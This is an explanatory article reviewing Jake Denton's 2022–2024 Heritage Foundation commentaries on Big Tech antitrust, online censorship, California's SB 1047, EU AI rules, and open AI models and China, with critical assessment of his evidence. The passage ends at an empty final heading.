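# Jake Denton's AI and technology research at the Heritage Foundation

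## Who is Jake Denton, and what did he publish at the Heritage Foundation?

Jake Denton is an American technology policy specialist. From 2022 to 2024 he wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, DC, about Chinese apps, artificial intelligence and "Big Tech" (the largest US technology companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft). In February 2025 he became chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law.

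At Heritage, Denton was a research associate in the Tech Policy Center, whose director, Kara Frederick, had earlier helped lead counterterrorism analysis at Facebook. He was early in his career, having graduated from American University in 2021, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025), a Reuters story. His work probably resembled that of a colleague one grade higher, whose Heritage profile, *Daniel Cochrane*, describes developing and promoting policy against tech censorship and surveillance and for the protection of children online. Denton mostly wrote opinion pieces and discussed them on podcasts.

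The exact dates when Denton joined and left Heritage are unclear. His earliest dated piece there, *China Is Infiltrating Kids' Video Games With Propaganda and Spyware*, came out on August 15, 2022. It is about the Chinese games company Tencent, and he discussed it on Heritage's podcast in *How China Is Taking Control of Video Gaming*. The latest piece on his author page is from June 12, 2024. Heritage's website now calls him a "former" research associate above his articles, including those from 2022, so the label doesn't show when he left. He had left by February 2025.

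### The publications

The list below combines Denton's author page at the Heritage Foundation with his contributor page at The Daily Signal, a news site Heritage launched, where several of the pieces first ran. The reading times are from Heritage.

| Date at Heritage | Title | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 15, 2022 | China Is Infiltrating Kids' Video Games With Propaganda and Spyware | 3 min |
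| Aug or Sept 2022 | Lawmakers Must Act as Biden Weaponizes Big Tech Against Americans | not known |
| Sept 30, 2022 | Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act Is a Strong Step Toward Big Tech Accountability | 5 min |
| Oct 14, 2022 | Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives | 3 min |
| Nov 3, 2022 | Government Officials Need To Ban TikTok From Operating in the U.S. | 3 min |
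| Nov 8, 2022 | Republican National Committee Targets Google Censorship in Lawsuit (with Hans von Spakovsky) | 4 min |
| Dec 8, 2022 | Apple May Soon Have To Choose Between China's WeChat, and Elon Musk's Twitter | 5 min |
| July 12, 2023 | The Tech Trajectory (with Brenda Hafera) | 4 min |
| Oct 11, 2023 | The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI | 4 min |
| Jan 31, 2024 | Safe Kids Online (an external item, not a commentary) | none given |
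| Mar 11, 2024 | Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab | 5 min |
| Apr 19, 2024 | Tik, Tok: Time Is Running Out for Senate To Pass ByteDance Bill | 5 min |
| May 8, 2024 | The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI | 6 min |
| June 12, 2024 | California's Gift to Big Tech | 5 min |

Denton's list has thirteen commentaries, and the reading times Heritage gives are all six minutes or less. None is a Backgrounder, Heritage's numbered series of long research papers, which includes Swanson and Richards' *Technology and the Human Person* (No. 3966, 2026). His pieces are newspaper-style arguments, usually about a bill or lawsuit then in the news, and should be judged as such.

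Heritage lists "The Tech Trajectory" as a four-minute commentary, though Radio America called it a "report" in its note for the podcast episode *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*. Denton summarized the piece on that episode, part of the radio show of The Federalist, a conservative magazine. He and Hafera describe an "addiction ladder" that starts with a six-month-old holding an iPad and ends with an adult who depends on devices for work, company and dating. They argue that even a harmless game or an alphabet app sets a child on the path to unhealthy use later. Denton pointed to rising depression, suicide and eating disorders and said it was very obvious that these correlate with the use of devices. Their argument also needs evidence that early exposure to harmless apps causes the later trouble, which a correlation alone doesn't provide.

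Denton favored legislation as the remedy. He supported a Utah proposal for a night-time curfew on children's social media and a federal child safety bill. He described the federal bill as modest, with children's accounts starting on strict settings that parents could loosen as the child grew. When asked about reforming Silicon Valley from within, he called the idea a fantasy and said the realistic course was for Congress to do its job.

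Four of the commentaries, beginning in October 2023, are about AI, and they use a few technical terms. An *open model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Denton calls such models "open source", though that term strictly requires more than released weights. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules work to the companies' advantage. Denton objects to AI safety rules largely because of capture, and his objection grew out of a view of Big Tech that Heritage had only just adopted.

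### Heritage changes its mind about Big Tech

As late as August 2021, Heritage was warning conservatives against using antitrust law on Big Tech. In *A Conservative Guide to the Antitrust and Big Tech Debate*, Bakst and Beaumont-Smith (2020) agreed that dominant platforms stifle some conservative speech but called antitrust "the wrong tool". They defended the consumer welfare standard, which has governed American antitrust law for about four decades and tests whether a company's conduct harms consumers economically, without considering wider political and social aims. Eight months later, they wrote in *Five Conservative Principles to Apply Against Weaponized Antitrust* (2021) that the answer to worries about Big Tech "is not to further empower Big government".

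Heritage published Frederick's *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism* on February 7, 2022. It lists the paper's reading time as over an hour, longer than Denton's twelve timed commentaries combined (52 minutes). Frederick (2022) argued that a handful of companies control the channels through which Americans get information, that they use this control against conservatives, and that they increasingly do so at the government's request. Frederick reasoned that when a company removes a post because officials want it gone, the difference between private and state power disappears. The paper's central example was Parler, a Twitter competitor popular with conservatives. After the Capitol riot of January 2021, Apple and Google dropped Parler from their app stores and Amazon's cloud service stopped hosting it, and Parler went offline.

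Frederick therefore recommended a long list of measures. Antitrust agencies should be funded to open aggressive investigations and examine Big Tech's mergers "past, present, and future". Congress should stop the five largest companies from favoring their own products. Companies that take down content for its political viewpoint should lose the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. If social media companies would not become more open about moderation, Congress should consider treating them as common carriers, like telephone companies, which must serve everyone alike. Frederick conceded that the measures carried costs and risks, and insisted that they applied only to technology companies and implied no support for wider intervention in the economy.

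Heritage Action (2022), the foundation's campaigning arm, endorsed the paper the day it was published. In *The empty conservative panic over Big Tech* (The Week), James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called it the "evil twin" of the 2020 paper and noted that Heritage had hired a new president between the two papers. IPI, another free-market group, asked in *Heritage's Big Tech Temper Tantrum* why Heritage's position had changed so fast when the issue had not.

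Matthew Feeney and Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote the fullest reply, which first challenged the evidence. Frederick had cited a finding that Twitter suspended conservatives and liberals at a ratio of 21 to 1. The dataset behind it contains 22 accounts, and 21 belong to Trump supporters, including the former Klan leader David Duke, the white supremacist Richard Spencer and the American Nazi Party. The figure therefore can't support the point Frederick used it to make. Some of the paper's other evidence holds up, such as the Wall Street Journal's report that Facebook's own researchers expected Breitbart, a right-wing site, to gain 20 percent more traffic if the company removed two internal tools.

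Feeney and Bourne thought the antitrust proposals were worse than the evidence. They argued that Frederick defined no market that the companies had monopolized and showed no harm to consumers on the usual measures. They thought Frederick started out wanting to change how platforms moderate speech, then looked for a law that might frighten them into it. They also found it odd to complain that government and Big Tech were too close and then give government more leverage over Big Tech.

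The main disagreement is about rights. Frederick held that a private company with enough power can take away a person's freedom of speech. Feeney and Bourne disagreed because the speaker can go elsewhere, and they pointed out that Rumble and Odysee had just offered to host the podcaster Joe Rogan. They did not discuss Parler, which is a difficult case for this argument because it was one of the alternative platforms and lost its own hosting. They also held that a government violates the First Amendment when it forces a company to carry speech.

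Heritage kept to its new line. In *The Conservative Weaponization of Government Against Tech* (October 2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes most of this program, described Heritage as a major source of anti-tech sentiment on the right.

### Denton's case against Big Tech in 2022

Denton's first pieces appeared six months after Frederick's paper, and three of them apply its recommendations to the week's news.

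Denton's most concrete paper is about merger fees. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the government beforehand and pay a filing fee. In September 2022 the House took up a package of three bills, the first of which would lower the fee for smaller deals and raise it for deals above $1 billion. In *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act Is a Strong Step*, Denton (2022) told conservatives to be "first in line to support it". The extra money would pay for lawsuits against Big Tech, and the Congressional Budget Office thought the change could cut the deficit by $1.4 billion over five years. The second bill would require merging companies to disclose subsidies from hostile foreign states, which Denton hoped would expose Chinese influence. The third would let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. In 2021 a judicial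 panel had moved Texas's suit against Google to New York over the state's objection.

The House passed the package on September 29, 2022, according to *The Bipartisan Consensus on Antitrust and Big Tech* (2022), a law journal post that also cites Denton's essay. Axios' *Mergers fees are the only antitrust common ground* (2022) explained that the Senate had passed its own version of the fee bill and still had to vote on the House's. President Biden signed the act that year, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group that counts it among the key accomplishments of Biden's competition agenda. Denton had promoted the fees as a resource for conservative administrations, without mentioning that a Democratic administration would be the first to spend them.

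When Denton joined the FTC in 2025, Axios' *Scoop* on the agency's new hires quoted a line about the government's "anemic enforcement of antitrust law" from the opening sentence of his merger essay.

Two weeks after that piece, Denton published a much angrier one, *Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives* (2022), which first ran in The Washington Times. He began with emails released by Missouri's attorney general, Eric Schmitt, that showed more than 45 federal officials in contact with social media companies about removing content. He then turned to the Election Integrity Partnership, a consortium of two university centers, a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank and the analytics firm Graphika. The partnership had flagged more than 4,800 web addresses as misinformation in the 2020 election and, Denton wrote, had since received millions in federal grants. He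 argued that because the Constitution forbids the government to abridge free speech, the government may not pay others to do it.

That principle is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to show that the partnership caused what happened to particular people. Denton's main example is Robby Starbuck, a candidate for Congress whose name Twitter hid from its search results during a primary, but Denton produced nothing that ties Twitter's decision to a request from the partnership. Later evidence bears more on the emails than on the grants. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (May 2024) announced a staff finding that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response to White House criticism. Feeney and Bourne had taken the opposing view in 2022, arguing that White House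 staff can ask Facebook to remove a post but cannot make it do so. Much then depends on when asking becomes coercion. The Supreme Court could have applied that distinction to these facts in June 2024 in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case that grew out of Schmitt's suit, but it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide the question.

The third piece was about a lawsuit that the Republican National Committee (RNC) filed against Google in California in October 2022, alleging that Gmail was diverting its campaign emails to spam folders. In *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*, Colvin and Liedtke (2022) reported that Google denied suppressing the emails. Two weeks later, in *Republican National Committee Targets Google Censorship in Lawsuit*, von Spakovsky and Denton (2022) took the RNC's side. Hans von Spakovsky was a senior legal fellow at Heritage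 who ran its work on election law.

Their article repeats the complaint's historical argument. In the nineteenth century, Western Union dominated the telegraph and discriminated against senders whose politics it disliked, so states including California passed laws that made telegraph companies carry messages without preference. They argue that if Google, with 53 percent of the country's email traffic by the RNC's count, is today's Western Union, California's law should bind it too. As evidence of bias, they cite a North Carolina State University study that, in their summary, found Republican candidates' emails went to spam at a rate 820 percent higher than Democrats' did. They also relay the RNC's view that the study proved deliberate censorship. A gap in spam rates cannot prove that by itself, because filters also respond to how recipients treat a sender's mail.

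The trial judge rejected Google's Section 230 defense but dismissed the suit because the RNC had not made out its claims, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026). On January 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). Much of the ruling rests on the RNC's statement that it was not a Gmail user. Google provides spam filtering to Gmail users, so the RNC was not Google's customer in the way a carrier has customers, and it had no standing under California's civil rights law. The judges added that the RNC had cited no authority for extending the state's common-carrier rules to email, and that a duty of care toward senders might discourage useful spam filtering. The RNC could not get an injunction because, by its own account, the diversion had stopped in October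 2022. The decision sets no precedent, and because the case ended before trial, no court determined whether Google had singled out Republican mail.

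## Why did he argue that AI safety rules help large technology companies?

Denton said in a July 2023 Fox News interview that Congress should pass some AI legislation, according to a Hawaii Tribune-Herald article published when he joined the FTC. But he came to oppose laws that treat the most powerful models as dangerous and put duties on whoever builds them. In three commentaries from the spring of 2024, he argued that such laws would hand the AI market to Big Tech, the companies he had spent much of 2022 attacking.

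### The argument

His argument starts with the power that closed models give the companies that own them. In March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, Denton wrote *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab* for the magazine Compact. He argued that a business that uses GPT or Gemini lets Microsoft or Google decide what content is acceptable, and may never notice because outsiders can't inspect the model. He quoted a boast by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would still have the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on. The remark suggests that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft. Denton also took it as proof of why companies keep their models closed, but it has little to do with that.

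In the essay, Denton also dismissed superintelligence as speculative and called unaccountable tech giants the real existential threat. Anyone who shares that view will see little benefit in safety rules to weigh against their drawbacks, which explains much of his disagreement with people who support such rules.

Many people outside the conservative movement also worry about concentration. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), which describes Big Tech companies trying to become "Big AI" through exclusionary practices. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that waiting too long to act could entrench the incumbents. The paper also aims to increase competition among the companies that supply computing power, which points to a cause of concentration unrelated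 to safety rules.

Denton added regulation to his argument in *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI* (May 2024), where he wrote that a handful of tech giants were lobbying for licensing rules, which would require developers to get official permission to build or release a model. In *California's Gift to Big Tech* (June 2024), he argued that rules could favor the giants because they can absorb reporting duties that are too much for developers with few resources. Open projects also suffer, because their developers can't tell whether a release will be praised or punished. As challengers drop out, the market consolidates, and everyone else has to use the closed models he had described in March.

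There is some evidence for the licensing step, though Denton cited none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups and so had money at stake, made Denton's argument in the Wall Street Journal in 2024. It complained that a new federal advisory board on AI safety included no startups among its 22 members, and said the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open models and deter competitors.

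As an alternative, Denton proposed regulating how people use a model and targeting specific risks. His only example of such a risk is privacy violations. He also conceded in the May essay that demanding more transparency about some privately developed models is reasonable, and he asked Congress to protect open ones.

### Who would SB 1047 have covered?

The June essay is about SB 1047, a bill by San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener that the California Senate had passed in May. It required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers also had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

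By June the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Denton gave the first figure as 10^26 operations *per second*, but the bill counted total operations, however long the training took. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

- 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

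This company would reach the threshold after nine and a half months of continuous training. It would need 250 billion such chips to do 10^26 operations every second. The slip was common, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also gave the threshold in "FLOPS". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) does contain a per-second figure, but that figure defines which data centers would have had to check their customers' identity.

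Denton also implied that GPT-4 had reached the threshold. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that amount, so the bill probably covered no model that existed then.

Denton acknowledged the $100 million test but called it insufficient to protect small developers. He argued that the reporting requirements would still burden "developers with meager resources" and that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could demand compliance from companies of any size. But the reporting duties applied to developers of covered models, and a developer that spends $100 million on computing for a single model does not have meager resources. His argument was stronger against the original bill, which also covered models that performed similarly to those above the threshold. As training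 methods improve, cheaper models match older expensive ones, so that clause could eventually have reached much smaller companies, but Wiener had removed it by the time Denton wrote.

Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build their products on models that larger companies give away, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The committee's staff also saw a problem with the June text, which kept the original developer responsible if someone else fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning starts to change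 a model's behavior at 50 to 100 examples, which the staff converted to about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of later changes.

Denton did not use this argument, though it would have helped him more than the ones he used. It has limits, since the bill required reasonable safeguards and exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. It also fits poorly with his account of who the victims are, because the developers most likely to release an open model costing over $100 million were companies like Meta, which is itself part of Big Tech. In his essay, Denton praises Meta's LLaMA models as a challenge to the corporate status quo.

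The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the bill would also entrench incumbents by treating models built on top of theirs more leniently than new ones, so fewer companies would train their own. Denton did not mention two provisions in the June version that could counter entrenchment. One required developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. The other planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

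### Who wanted the bill?

Most of the large technology companies that were supposed to benefit from SB 1047 opposed it. Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places for AI development, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Microsoft told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law. Startup investors also opposed the bill. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter against it that more than 130 founders signed, and a16z (2024) sent its own.

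Denton saw the "hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many of the roughly 400 AI bills then before state legislatures. He thought it worked through trade associations and new, well-funded nonprofits. In California, the trade associations opposed SB 1047. Nonprofits did sponsor the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but Denton offered no evidence that they were acting for a technology company. Teri Olle, the director of another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, expressed a view of the industry similar to Denton's. In a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, she said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable" for its power.

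Anthropic, which develops closed models, comes closest to fitting his thesis. After the bill was amended, the company decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In its letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill would affect large developers like itself while "largely exempting smaller players". But it had also lobbied to weaken the regulator, the opposite of what one would expect if Denton were right.

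A law can help a company that dislikes it, so the large companies' opposition doesn't prove Denton wrong. OpenAI may have wanted a federal law that it could shape more easily. Even so, Denton needed to show that the bill's costs would burden OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI, and the $100 million test made that difficult.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener accepted major changes on August 15, 2024. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, which Denton had called a "bureaucratic Leviathan", and removed the penalty of perjury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Developers would send their safety measures to the state attorney general instead. Ari Kagan, the cofounder of an AI startup that backed the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Division weakened it. But Anthropic noted that some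 of the Division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. The final text also kept a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the threshold. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the amendments were more about optics than substance and did little for open-source developers.

The bill never required a license, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported it partly for that reason in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. In June, though, the Assembly committee had proposed something close to a license. Starting in 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final bill required a yearly audit instead.

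Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main reason resembles Denton's objection that size does not make a model dangerous. Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that the bill would entrench incumbents, and he rejected the view that California should not act.

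Newsom's reasoning poses a problem for Denton, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a careful regulator will want to look at small developers too. The size threshold Denton attacked also kept startups out of the bill. Regulating uses of AI has a similar drawback, since a rule about AI and medical records applies to a ten-person company as well as to Google. Regulating uses would also do little about the harms SB 1047 addressed. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, and the dispute was over what a developer should do before releasing a model that might help someone build one.

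### Europe's treatment of open models

The EU AI Act differentiates between open and closed models, although Denton argued in the May essay that it does not. Article 53 excuses developers of open general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying it to companies that build on the model. Those developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

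The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on criteria that include its number of users. So Denton was right that the Commission has wide discretion and that the largest open models get no relief from these duties, but he wrongly extended this to open models in general. He also cited warnings from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, whose executives had signed an open letter about an earlier draft in June 2023, months before negotiators agreed on the final treatment of open models.

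### Lobbyists and safety institutes

Denton cited a 185 percent surge in AI-related lobbying in 2023 as evidence that a few giants were driving American policy. The number matches an analysis that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, did for CNBC. OpenSecrets found that the number of organizations that reported lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to more than 450 in 2023. Growth in the number of organizations lobbying is odd evidence that a few companies dominated. The giants may well have outspent the rest, but this count doesn't measure spending.

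The same essay opens with the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that had just agreed to work together. Denton described their partnership as a thinly veiled attempt to control what AI systems can say and do, but he cited no test or guideline that did so. Both institutes focused on whether models could help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Newsom described the American institute in his veto message as developing guidance on national security risks, and Anthropic expected that guidance to be non-binding. The British institute also studied AI's effects on society, which gave Denton's charge slightly more support. His argument about regulatory capture was stronger here than in California, because OpenAI had endorsed a Senate bill to give the American institute the backing of Congress.

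Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI bodies. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained, much as Denton had, that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship. Both bodies kept testing for cyber and biological risks.

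### Size, revenue and the newer laws

There is a good technical reason to doubt size as a measure of danger, which Denton did not mention. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would miss a growing number of capable models. Denton instead thought the bill would catch too many developers. The similar-performance clause, which he criticized as vague, might have caught the models that the threshold missed.

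After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower law, SB 53, which his office presented as turning the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. It took effect in January 2026. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. This threshold answers much of the objection about small developers, because a startup that raises enough money for one enormous training run stays below it until it has a large business.

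## Why did he favor open models, and how did that fit his views on China?

Denton recommended open release several months before he wrote against AI safety laws, and at first his reason was China. President Biden had just promised to work with "our competitors" to harness AI for good. In *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, Frederick and Denton (2023) replied that this would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. They wanted American companies to share parts of their AI systems with the world, but also to keep AI from the Chinese military. Those aims are hard to reconcile, because anyone can download an open model, including the Chinese military.

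### The case against working with Beijing

Much of the commentary lists what the Chinese state does with AI. In Xinjiang, in western China, a state data system flags whole categories of people for detention. iFlytek has worked with the government on software to identify individual voices in phone calls. Facial recognition standards sort people by eyebrow size and skin color. Later research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, supports the general picture. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) draws on procurement documents, job postings and tests of language models to show how the Chinese Communist Party uses such models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads.

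Frederick and Denton also wrote that China "maintains 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries". The count probably comes from an ASPI map of Chinese technology companies' business abroad. When ASPI updated the map in November 2019, the legal news site JD Supra reported that it included 295 surveillance relationships in 96 countries. According to ASPI's *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, an update to the database added iFlytek, Yitu and CloudWalk, and Frederick and Denton name all three in their commentary. If the map is the source, the figure was about four years old when they introduced it with the word "today".

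Huawei's projects in Islamabad, Lahore and Punjab had also run into political, technical and financial setbacks, according to *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021) in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. Frederick and Denton, by contrast, present Pakistan as a country where Chinese technology already helps the government control its citizens. Chinese police and surveillance technology has clearly spread, however. Scharre (2023), a defense analyst, told a congressional commission that at least 80 countries had adopted it. American companies sell surveillance AI abroad too, though China sells more.

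The commentary cites a 2020 Pentagon report as evidence of the military threat. The report describes uncrewed boats for the South China Sea and armed drone swarms that reportedly use AI to find and attack targets. The commentary also quotes General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2019 that the work of companies like Google in China gave "a direct benefit" to the Chinese military. Beijing has a policy of steering civilian technology toward military goals.

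This is good evidence against developing AI jointly with China, but it has little bearing on whether to agree on rules. Two governments can accept a limit without exchanging technology. Biden and Xi Jinping did this in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Frederick and Denton had a better argument about rules for what AI may say. China had proposed requiring generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and it is hard to see what speech rules the two countries could share.

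The commentary proposes three alternatives to cooperation. The United States should assert itself more in the international bodies that set technical standards, where China had been gaining influence. American companies should openly release parts of their AI systems, so that outsiders can find possible malicious uses and American versions become established before Chinese ones. Congress should promote explainable AI, methods that show how a model arrived at its output, so that the people affected by a model can audit it.

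China sits on the main standards bodies, so the first remedy still means negotiating with Beijing, though from a stronger position. Explainable AI could help an American challenge a decision. It would do much less to stop the abuse the commentary cites, algorithms that secretly sort people by ethnicity, because the police who use them presumably want that result.

### What openness was supposed to achieve

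Denton made his case for open models in 2024. In his May essay on Europe for the Heritage Foundation, he argued that open release invites "the world's brightest minds" to test and improve a model, while closed systems stay hidden from public scrutiny. In his March essay in Compact, he used Google's chatbot Gemini as an example of what secrecy can hide. Soon after its release, users found that it would not produce images of white people. Denton argued that without access to the training data, the algorithms and the decision-making process, nobody outside Google could tell where such biases came from.

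Open weights solve only part of that problem. A researcher who has the weights can run a model privately, test it repeatedly and retrain it to remove a bias, but the weights do not reveal what was in the training data. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", and that the Linux Foundation's definition requires information about training data. If Llama had Gemini's fault, its users could probably correct it but might never learn the cause.

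Denton's economic argument was that small teams can compete with established companies by building on shared work. That is plausible for companies that make products with AI, since they avoid the cost of training a model. In Compact, he supported this argument with the history of open software, citing Linux, Firefox and Android. Android is an awkward example because Google gave it away and came to dominate phone software with it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that technology giants can likewise use openness in AI to entrench their power.

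He also thought that American models would carry American values abroad. In the May essay he called locking AI away "a death sentence for our competitiveness" and said that the best way to protect national security was to make sure those values shaped the technology's development. But anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so a closed model, which keeps the behavior its developer chose, may be better for spreading values.

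### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Frederick and Denton's example of open release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. They called OpenAI's release of a smaller version "good practice" but didn't mention why it was smaller. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". The first version released was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI then gradually released larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full model's implications, and it published the full model that November.

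GPT-2 could support a cautious regulator's case as easily as Denton's. OpenAI looked for harm before releasing the model, which is roughly what the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted developers to do. But OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the early alarm may have been exaggerated.

By June 2024 Denton was citing GPT-2 to make a different point. In his essay on the California bill, which the Heritage Foundation republished from Compact, he credited the model's release with a patent-claim generator and the text game AI Dungeon. He described OpenAI's turn to closed models and its partnership with Microsoft as a loss of that creativity. But OpenAI first withheld a model when it was still a nonprofit, before Microsoft had invested, so money may explain much of what it did later but not that first decision.

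Meta's LLaMA models, his newer example, better support the argument about competition. Denton wrote that they often rivaled closed models while using a fraction of the computation. But startups building on LLaMA depend on a Big Tech company, since Meta sets the license terms and can stop releasing new models whenever that suits its business. Users would keep the versions they had already downloaded, an advantage over renting a closed model, but those versions would become outdated.

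### The Chinese military and Llama

Two reports on November 1, 2024 gave a concrete example of the main objection to open models. The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a tool called ChatBIT. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it on one of Meta's Llama models, which had 13 billion parameters, or weights. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather and process intelligence, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Meta's license prohibits military use, and the company called this use unauthorized, but it has few ways to enforce its terms once the weights are public.

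Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, found further cases for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Engineers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system continually adjusted tactics. In one simulation, using both raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Police researchers were studying how Llama could summarize reports and predict where officers should go first. The predictive use should have troubled Denton most, because he and Frederick had warned a year earlier about Chinese policing technology "with predictive analytics". Cheung called the license restrictions "paper tigers" and wanted stronger oversight.

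Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought both reports were badly misleading and answered them in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*. The model ChatBIT was built on was 18 months old and ranked last, in 155th place, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The best Chinese model ranked sixth, ahead of Llama 3.1. The researchers had trained a model on military documents and found, unsurprisingly, that it answered basic military questions better than comparable models without that training. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first LLaMA, so Ball is probably right that it was the earlier model.

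Ball's reply works well against ChatBIT but less well against the jamming study, which used a newer model and measured a gain, though only in simulation, on a task that matters in combat. The reply also depends on how weak the model was and how strong China's own models were, and both can change. Ball accepted this and wrote that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to release, but Denton set no such limit in his commentaries.

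Ball also made a stronger case for American openness than Denton had. Nearly all programming languages use English words, and much of the free software the world runs on came from Americans, under licenses that reflect American law. Chinese weapons probably depend on some of it. Ball thinks the United States gained far more by setting these standards than it lost by helping its rivals, and that open models could do the same. Retraining defeats Denton's argument about values but not this one, because people who change a model's behavior still build on American tools and formats. Ball admitted not knowing whether AI would be more like software or more like weapons.

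### Open models in 2026

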